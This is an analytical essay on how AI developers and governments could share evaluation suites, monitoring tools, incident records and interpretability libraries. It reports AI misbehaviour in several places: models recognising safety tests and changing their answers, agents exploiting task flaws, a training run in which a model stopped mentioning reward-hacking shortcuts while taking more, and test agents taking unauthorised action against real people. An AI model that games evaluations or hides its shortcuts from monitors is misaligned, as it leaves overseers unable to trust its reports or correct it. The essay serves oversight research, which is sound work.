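When test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can recall the answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model truly answers 40% of a test's questions, but has memorised a random quarter of the test. It gets all of that quarter right and 40% of the rest:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55

The model scores 55%, and would rank above a better one that truly answers 50% and has seen nothing. In general, a model that has memorised a fraction *m* and truly answers a fraction *t* scores

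*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)·*t*

A steward who knew *m* could infer *t*, but *m* is usually unknown, sometimes even to the developer. OpenAI suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. An agent that can browse the web may also find the answers during the test.

Another check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If the model scores 55% on 400 old questions and 40% on 100 new ones, the 15-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 25 new questions, the same gap would be about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be chance. A steward therefore needs a steady supply of new questions just to check whether the old ones are still valid.

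Questions also go stale without leaking. In the model of Esposito and Zhang, the power of an item to tell good systems apart is

φ(*θ* − *c*)·(1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z*, from 0 to 1, measures how far the item has leaked or how far developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. An item that every model answers tells us nothing about which is better, and nor does one that they all fail. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, lasted about 18 months before models passed the human level. As models improve, replacement items have to be harder, so upkeep gets more expensive.

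Esposito and Zhang conclude that a steward should keep the current questions secret, because publishing them makes the test less valid. They also conclude that it should publish its procedures, such as how it selects authors and checks answers, to make the test easier to trust. Each round, the steward can add new questions and release the ones it retires so that outsiders can look for errors. To show that it didn't swap questions after seeing the results, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file before the test, which anyone can later check against the released file.

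### Who sees the secret questions

In an outside evaluation, testers want to keep their questions private from the developer, who wants to keep the model's weights private from them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy and argue that outside evaluation can't work well until both sides have this privacy.

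| Where the test runs | What could leak | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The questions | The developer, not to keep them or train on them |
| The tester's computers | The model's weights | The tester, not to copy or lose them |
| A steward's computers | Both | The steward |
| A sealed environment that neither side can look into | Neither, if it works | The makers of the hardware and software |

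The last arrangement, in which the evaluator can't read the model's weights and the developer can't find out exactly which tests the evaluator ran, is the most attractive for rivals. More than 100 contributors, including Chinese and American researchers, call it the ideal in an international consensus they drew up after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They agree that such infrastructure is technically possible, but that developers and evaluators have put little of it into practice. They haven't settled how much access each kind of test requires.

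Sealing the environment still leaves a need to trust whoever chooses the questions. The tester also has to know that the model inside is the one customers will use, which attestation is meant to verify.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often get limited access, little information and not much time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

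### Tests that teach the danger

A test of a dangerous ability can give someone who wants to build that ability useful information as well as a score to aim for. For example, an answer key that explains why a virus experiment failed is also a guide to fixing it. Even without the answers, a good set of questions shows which steps experts consider hardest.

A test that can be scored automatically can also be used to train a model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model each time it succeeds at a task, so it needs many tasks and an automatic way to recognise success. Cyberattack exercises provide both, since a program can easily check whether the model got into the target computer. Someone who obtained a government's best exercises could train a model on them until it passed.

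Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities differ in how openly they are shared. WMDP, released in 2024, has 3,668 public multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It excludes sensitive material and covers knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, has 322 practical questions about laboratory work and is shared only with selected organisations. WMDP is easier to share but gives weaker evidence, because a model could know the background and still be unable to help in a laboratory.

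The harm from publishing a test also depends on how much of its content is already public. Cybench, one of the tests in Inspect Evals, consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions, so attackers gain little from having them collected in one place. An exercise modelled on a country's real power network could show attackers weaknesses they don't already know about, so no government would give one to a rival.

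### How hard to push the model

The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how hard the tester tries. When UK AISI raised the token budget for a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on the model's ability. An institute with a tenth of the money could test the same model in good faith and report that it is less dangerous.

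A low success rate may not be reassuring either. If each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker can expect to pay

$50 / 0.02 = $2,500

for one success, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the cost per success as well as the rate.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When its staff read the transcripts, they found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A shared database that kept only the first figure would have listed about twice the corrected estimate.

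A common suite needs one setup for comparing models fairly and another for measuring the most each can do. The first holds the tools and budget constant, while the second gives each model whatever suits it best. OpenAI proposes its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as one possible fixed setup for comparing coding agents. Anyone can read its code, but OpenAI decides how it changes and presumably builds it around its own models. A steward that adopted it would be relying on a tool controlled by one of the developers being evaluated.

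Developers know best how to draw out their own models' full capabilities, but they have reason to keep those techniques from competitors. OpenAI gives outside evaluators specific guidance on drawing out its models' capabilities, which seems a sensible compromise.

### Models that recognise the test

OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays this from a report by the technology site The Decoder. Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool replies can reveal the test.

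It is less clear how much this distorts results. When Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead to restrictions on it, the model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the control samples.

The clearest change in behaviour comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in a task 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

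Anthropic's audits found signs that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic barely estimates whether that awareness made the model look better or worse.

Test awareness could hide bad behaviour or exaggerate it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between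 tests and real use. Testers can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, because the test hid bad behaviour in peralice's experiment and exaggerated it in OpenAI's.

Sharing a suite probably makes it easier for models to recognize it as a test. Thousands of people publish code, transcripts and papers about a popular test, and later models that train on this material may learn what the test is for as well as how it looks. If every institute used the same scenarios, their results would all be distorted in the same way. Institutes can share the harness, but the scenarios should come from several authors who don't show one another their work. OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use, which outsiders can't do without the company's usage data.

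American and Chinese developers share this problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by Neo Research, a safety laboratory, that models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Methods for making tests more realistic would help both countries, and they reveal less about a model's abilities than elicitation methods do.

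### Testing by rivals and governments

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic wanted to compare notes because test scenarios can vary in so many ways that no single team could explore them all. Agreeing on a common score would be hard, however. In OpenAI's test for made-up facts, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. A single score would have to reflect a judgment about whether declining to answer or answering wrongly is worse, and the two companies might well disagree.

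Government institutes have also tested models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024. A wider international network later tested models in ten languages, and then tested AI agents. These exercises were meant to compare testing methods, not to rank the models. China doesn't belong to the network, so the cooperation is among states that mostly trust one another.

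METR has come closest to testing rival companies on the same terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a public one after each company had approved which of its confidential information could be disclosed. The companies didn't need joint ownership because they all accepted the same tester.

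In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Outsiders used to test mostly finished models, which is too late to catch problems that arise during training or internal use, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues.

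Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement in detail:

- Transluce gets six weeks of access to several models, at least one of them internal, and to some of OpenAI's unpublished tests.
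- OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- OpenAI approves the staff and may ask for redactions.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme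 and the choice of assessors but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

Evaluators need more than access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that their results are useful once they are inside a company. An assessor that can't choose what to examine or show its evidence can spend months there and still produce little that others can rely on. Apollo, for instance, may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which lets readers judge how much is missing.

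Readers also have to trust the assessor. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator from judging a company leniently in the hope of being invited back. A common fund that paid evaluators would not remove that temptation, since the developer would still decide which evaluators get access.

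### Which parts to share

| Part | Gain from common use | Supplied anyway? | Harm from disclosure | Can all parties check it? | Cost if it fails everywhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | High | Yes | Low | Yes | Moderate, but high for isolation code | Open licence, separate owners |
| Practice items | Moderate | Mostly | Low | Yes | Low | Open licence, separate owners |
| Held-out items on ordinary hazards | High | Too few | High, because a leak ruins them | After retirement | High | Joint ownership by testers, not developers |
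| Biological and cyber items | Moderate | By some governments and specialists | High | Only by those admitted | High | Private, with exchange between trusted institutes |
| Elicitation methods | High | Yes, by developers | Moderate | Partly | High, because testers would miss dangers | Open baseline; best methods disclosed to testers only |
| Scores and test conditions | High | Partly | Low | Yes, with the logs | Moderate | Published, with logs open to other testers |

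The harness doesn't need joint owners as long as UK AISI keeps it open and listens to its users. A shared log format would make it easier to switch to another harness, because institutes using different software could still read one another's results. The institutes should also maintain a second harness and occasionally run the same test on both, which would expose scoring errors that might go unnoticed with only one.

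Joint ownership makes the most sense for held-out test questions on ordinary hazards, such as fraud or dangerous medical advice. These questions are expensive, they become less reliable with repeated use, and whoever chooses them has power over every developer's results. Several government institutes could each contribute money and new questions, and vote on when to retire old ones. Developers could challenge a faulty question once it was public, but would have no say in choosing the next ones.

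Sharing secret test questions between the United States and China would be difficult, because neither could prove to the other that it had kept the questions from its own companies. They could still run the same testing software with separate secret sets, publish cryptographic fingerprints of the sets beforehand, and exchange the harmless questions after retiring them. Their scores wouldn't be strictly comparable, but if a model did well on one country's set and badly on the other's, both would have a reason to look for a leak.

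## Monitoring tools and incident records

"Monitoring" can mean reading what an AI agent did and wrote, watching user traffic for misuse, or recording incidents across companies. Each activity uses different software and data, but in all three the software is much easier to share than the data.

### Agents, users and incidents

Software that monitors an agent reads the record of its work, including its messages, the commands it ran, and its written reasoning (the notes a model writes on the way to an answer). A live monitor can pause the agent or alert a person, while one that runs afterwards can only report. Either kind may be little more than another model with instructions about what to look for. A rival would learn little about a company from those instructions but could learn a great deal from the records, which may contain customers' documents and passwords. Developers also treat written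 reasoning as a trade secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that a model's reasoning can reveal information left out of its answer and help others reproduce its abilities.

To detect misuse by people, traffic monitoring software groups accounts that behave alike. It needs users' requests and account details, because one account's requests may look harmless. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to distill it, or train their own models on its answers. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily send, so only someone who could connect the accounts could detect the campaign. Sharing the raw data with a competitor would expose customers' private conversations.

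An incident record describes which system failed, what it did, whom it harmed and what stopped it. The software for keeping these records is just a form and a database, but companies have strong legal and commercial reasons to keep the data from competitors, regulators and courts.

### Transect

A score may not show how an agent got its result. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. That October it released Transect, an open tool that helps people find such behaviour in transcripts too long to read.

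An analyst writes a Spec, a reusable file that describes a family of tests and defines the activities to look for. Transect then numbers the agent's outputs in order and runs two kinds of scanner over them. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as how many tokens each output used and when a person sent the agent a message. Judged scanners use a model to label what the agent was doing. The results appear together on the timeline, so a reviewer can see, for instance, whether the agent changed what it was doing just after a person intervened.

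Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate this on an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 that had to write a machine learning paper. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the judge labelled 56 as reflection and only two as hypothesis formation. Of the millions of tokens used, about three quarters went to writing and reviewing the manuscript and about 22,000 to thinking up solutions. A further check found 20 of the paper's 46 references in public registries, and another eight matched by title only. For a human-written paper on the same problem, it found 60 of 69, and another five matched by title only.

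The labels are less certain than the token counts. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each output five times and gave 82% of them the same research label every time. Checking whether these consistent labels were also accurate would require comparing them with human experts' labels, which Pilditch and colleagues did not have. The agent was also Claude Opus 4.7, which is a further weakness because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

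Governments already cooperate on this sort of software without owning it together. According to NIST, CAISI helped shape features of Inspect Scout, the British framework on which Transect is built. Each government can write its own Spec and keep it secret. The transcript was harder to get. The demonstration depended on CRUX, a research project, providing one from its own tests. A company would be much slower to release a record of an agent working for a customer. It can instead let reviewers examine the data without releasing it, as OpenAI is doing with Transluce.

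### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Rival developers that run the same monitor may still get results they can't compare. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing, which models don't do reliably. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned doing so only 25% of the time.

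Training can weaken a model's habit of mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the test but doesn't work otherwise. The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

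*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as reporting that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number grew by the same 26%, it would have taken 126 at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
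| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted only the shortcuts a model admitted to would show a 10% improvement while the actual number of shortcuts rose by 25%. If one developer's model behaved like the model at the start of the run and a rival's behaved like the model at the end, a jointly owned monitor of this kind would make the rival's model look safer even though it took more shortcuts.

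The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison covers only wording, so something else may have caused the extra shortcuts.

Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers that wanted to compare results from a common monitor would all have to follow a similar rule, and tell one another when they accidentally broke it. Even then the results might not be fully comparable, because Gemini models are, according to Cheng, better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The monitor should therefore also check the agent's actions, since that check doesn't rely on what the agent discloses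 in its reasoning.

### Sharing warnings about misuse

Companies have a clear reason to pool what they learn from traffic. Chinese AI companies spread their distillation across American providers so that no single provider would detect it, according to a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published in September 2026. Suppose that four developers each investigate any group of similar accounts that sends a million requests in a month. None of them would investigate a campaign that sent 800,000 requests to each, although it sent 3.2 million in total.

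They could catch it without exchanging conversations. A warning might contain only network addresses, payment details and a description of the pattern. Companies can also replace an email address with its cryptographic fingerprint, which another company can recognise only if it has the same address on file. This protects privacy less than it seems to, because anyone with a long list of addresses can compute their fingerprints and look for matches.

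A collection of warnings works best as a club good, because the people the warnings describe would like to read them.

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs such a club. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern, with an emphasis on risks to public safety and national security. Its best-known use is to detect distillation. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum for this purpose, but that doubts about antitrust law limited how much they shared. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to remove those doubts.

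Distillation is partly a safety problem. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the originals from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But the members are also protecting their products from cheaper competitors, and a group that decides who counts as a threat could use that power to hold back rivals. Using the warnings against distillation also rules out sharing them with China, because the American agencies name six Chinese developers and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

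### The counter-terrorism database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shows what can go wrong when rival companies share a secret list. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a common database of terrorist images and videos in 2016 and founded GIFCT the following year. It later became an independent nonprofit.

When a member finds such a video, it computes a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same if someone compresses or slightly alters the file, whereas a cryptographic hash would change completely. The member adds the hash and a label to the database but does not share the video. Other members compare new uploads with the stored hashes, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. By the end of 2022 the database held about 2.1 million hashes of roughly 370,000 distinct items.

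To join GIFCT, a company must ban terrorist activity in its terms of service, be able to act on users' reports, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. Meeting these conditions may not be enough, because the board can also reject applicants. WIRED reported in 2024 that the board had turned down TikTok, a direct competitor of several members.

Civil-society groups complained to the European Parliament in 2019 that nobody outside the companies could check what was in the database. Evelyn Douek, in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), argued that such arrangements let a few large platforms set limits on speech everywhere without answering to anyone for their mistakes. If one member wrongly labels footage that documents a war crime, other platforms may remove it too, and the person who posted it may never learn why. GIFCT has since published its categories and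 annual totals, from which outsiders can learn how much the database holds but not whether the entries are correct.

Mistaken warnings about AI users could do similar harm. If one developer reported a legitimate virologist as a weapons threat and the others closed the virologist's accounts, that scientist would lose access to every leading model at once. A club of AI developers would need an outside auditor with the right to inspect a random sample of entries, and a way for people to appeal. It should also let each member decide how to respond to a warning.

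### Reporting one's own incidents

The most useful incident reports come from the organisation responsible. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had open access to the internet. On July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour and published its account a week later. Only AISI could have supplied the total number of runs, which readers need to judge how common the behaviour was.

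Outsiders often can't establish the basic facts of an incident. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects notable cases of agents acting on the public internet, some written up by volunteers. One entry from October 2026 describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers in five archives, but the model and its operator are unknown.

Companies have good reasons to stay silent. A report can lead to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity, and may reveal how a product works. Suppose that each of five developers has one incident a year. Reporting it costs the developer 3 and saves each of the other four 2. If all five report, each comes out ahead by

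4 × 2 − 3 = 5

but a developer that hides its incident while the others report gains 8. A club can exclude members who don't pay their fees, but not members who don't report, because nobody else knows that there was anything to report.

Making reporting less risky is more promising. In American aviation, pilots have sent reports of their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names and has no power to punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system would suit near misses in AI, where nobody has been hurt and other developers can still learn from the mistake. It shouldn't shield a company that has caused serious harm, because its victims need the evidence.

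The law can also require reports. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. That deadline suits a regulator, but another developer whose system has the same flaw needs to know sooner. An early warning needs little detail. Within a day, a company could send other developers a short alert describing what happened and how to check for the same problem, without customers' names or trade secrets. It could later send the full account to a steward that keeps it confidential. The Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents.

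Rival states have agreed to report accidents to each other before. Five months after the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, governments including the United States, the Soviet Union and China signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. When an accident affects other countries, the state where it happened must report the time, the location and what was released, but it does not have to open its reactors to its rivals. An equivalent for AI would be easier to evade, because other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders, while a failure inside a data centre may leave no trace abroad.

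### What to own in common

| Part | Gain from common use | Supplied anyway? | Harm from disclosure | Can all parties check it? | Cost if it fails everywhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript-analysis software | High | Yes | Low | Yes | Moderate | Open licence, separate owners |
| Definitions of behaviours to look for | Moderate | Partly | Low for most | Yes | Moderate, because everyone would miss the same things | Published common set, with private additions |
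| Transcripts and written reasoning | Moderate | Yes, by developers | High | Only by reviewers on site | High, if they leak | Private, with outside reviewers admitted |
| User traffic | Moderate | Yes, by developers | High | No | High, if it leaks | Private |
| Warnings about misuse | High | Partly | Moderate | Only by members and auditors | High for people wrongly listed | Joint ownership by a club, with outside audit and appeals |
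| Incident definitions and identifiers | High | Too little | Low | Yes | Moderate | Joint ownership, published |
| Incident reports | High | Too few | Moderate | Partly | Moderate | Confidential steward, with public summaries |

Developers and governments should jointly own the incident definitions, because whoever writes them decides what counts as a failure. A definition that covered only physical injury, for example, would have left out the AISI incident. The identifiers need a single registry, which should have several funders so that it doesn't depend on one government the way the CVE catalogue does. Developers can own the warnings among themselves, but the steward of the full incident reports should answer to someone other than the developers. Otherwise, developers would decide how much the public learns about their own mistakes.

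## Interpretability libraries

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Interpretability researchers study the model's activations instead. They need a library to read and change the activations, trained components to help interpret them, and enough computing power to run the model. Copying a library costs almost nothing, but training the components can be very expensive, and computing time that one researcher uses is unavailable to everyone else.

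### How an experiment works

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example that uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. A full experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. The researcher loads the model and chooses a prompt, in this case "The truth is the".
2. The library runs the model and records its answer, along with its activations at chosen points.
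3. The researcher runs the same prompt again, but has the library set three of the thousands of numbers in layer 16 to 10 before the calculation continues.
4. The researcher compares the two answers. Here the change reverses the meaning, so that the model might write "lie" instead of "truth".

Researchers change a model's internal values to test whether they affect its answer, because recording them shows only that certain values are high when the model gives that answer. The change takes three lines of code with the NNsight library and six without it, so a library saves work, but a skilled programmer could manage without one.

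Single activations are often hard to interpret, because the same number may be high for several unrelated reasons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations, *x*, as a much longer list of features, *f*, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

*f* = σ(*A*·*x* + *a*)  
*x̂* = *B*·*f* + *b*

Here σ replaces small values with zero. Training adjusts *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to minimise

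|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

so a larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. For most users of its Gemma models, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends sparse autoencoders with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. Some features have a fairly clear meaning. One responds to online scams and is active on words such as "Nigerian Prince".

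### The main tools and their maintainers

The researcher Neel Nanda started **TransformerLens**. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then its maintainer, asked on the funding site Manifund for $10,000 for two months' work, plus $3,000 for an assistant. A commenter there counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research. Nanda paid for the two months, and Meyer later found enough money to work full time until the end of the year.

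Meyer then stepped back, and a former colleague, Jonah Larson, took over in February 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains that contributors used to rewrite every new type of model inside the library, which was slow and introduced bugs. Version 3.0, released in April, wraps the original models instead and supports 48 types. Maintenance still looks limited. TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that one set of tests for the older code is switched off, so changes to that code are largely untested.

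**NNsight** has had steadier support. It comes from Northeastern University, as does the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for NDIF that also covers training for researchers. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, the agency had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, and the award runs until April 2028.

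**Neuronpedia** is a website where people can browse a model's features and test the effects of changing them. Johnny Lin leads it at Decode Research, a small organisation. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of its code and more than four terabytes of data. In it, Lin wrote that a shortage of engineering time had limited how many researchers Neuronpedia could work with, and he thanked several philanthropic funds. Small donations don't seem to help much, since Decode's donation page lists one donor, who also writes for Neuronpedia's blog.

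Anthropic's **circuit-tracer** package draws a graph of the features that led a model to its answer. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote it with Decode Research (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It runs on TransformerLens by default and on NNsight for models that TransformerLens doesn't support. Neuronpedia displays its graphs, and those for Gemma 2 use components that Google DeepMind trained. A tool from one frontier developer therefore depends on a competitor's components and on a library that has had to ask for donations. The organisations combined their work under open licences without owning any of it jointly.

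### What copying costs

Anyone can copy these libraries, and a well-funded institute can write its own. UK AISI wrote one because existing tools were too slow for the largest open models or couldn't run them. In its own test, reported in *vLLM-Lens*, the new library was about 11 times faster than the current version of NNsight and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. But it supports fewer kinds of experiment, and a faster version of NNsight was already in development.

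Producing trained components in bulk takes a lot of computing power and storage. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training a single sparse autoencoder for a language model took about 24 hours on one chip. Each autoencoder fits only one place in one model, so studying a whole model takes many. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 for *Gemma Scope* (2024). This took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Its second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covered every size of Gemma 3 and required about 110 petabytes of storage.

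Once trained and published, these components are a public good like published code, but each new model needs a new set. Google paid for two large suites, but by the second it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Neuronpedia's *gemma-4-e4b* lists a set from Decode Research, not Google, for one of the newer Gemma 4 models. A library can last for years with an interested maintainer, but the supply of components depends on someone deciding, for each new model, that a set is worth the expense.

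Computing power is rivalrous. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* describes a service that runs on one machine with eight H200 chips and six with four smaller chips each. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models on offer, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

of the roughly 1,130 gigabytes of memory on the eight large chips, so that machine can't hold a second model of the same size.

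NDIF reduces this rivalry by letting many people use one loaded model. NNsight turns an experiment into a list of operations, which the service applies without permanently changing the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that Anthropic's private system, Garçon, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each of them needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF's users can share a copy, but they still compete for time on the chips.

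NDIF can also exclude people. NNsight is available worldwide, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computing to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. The service is therefore a private good in the economist's sense, although it is free to use. Access is limited in a different way when nobody provides the computing. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* can browse Alibaba's components, but they can't run new text through the model unless Neuronpedia turns that function on.

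### Does interpretability make models more capable?

A shared interpretability library might help a rival build a stronger model, if understanding a model helps people improve it. Alibaba promotes its sparse autoencoders as a way to improve models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes them as useful for developing models as well as inspecting them, and Alibaba Cloud lists training and optimisation among their uses.

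Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Researchers used the method to find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. Fixing that fault improves the product but has little to do with safety.

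The same method has helped with safety. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked automated investigators to find it without seeing the training data. The investigators succeeded 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Signs that Claude suspected it was being tested also appeared in the method's descriptions for 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of the real conversations examined. These descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for other evidence before trusting them.

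These cases show that interpretability can improve a model, but they don't measure by how much. Withholding the libraries would do little to prevent such improvements. Alibaba and Anthropic already have their own tools, so withholding would mainly hurt universities and small institutes. A detailed finding about how to train a stronger model would help a rival more than the libraries would, and a developer can keep that finding private while sharing the code.

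Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also warn that people could use such tools to exploit a model's weaknesses. For example, someone could find and suppress the activations that make an open-weight model refuse a request. But anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the library adds little to a risk that releasing the weights has already created.

### Open code and closed models

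An open library doesn't give outsiders access to a closed model. Anthropic used its natural-language method on Claude but released trained versions only for open models. Other researchers can repeat the procedure but can't check Anthropic's findings about Claude.

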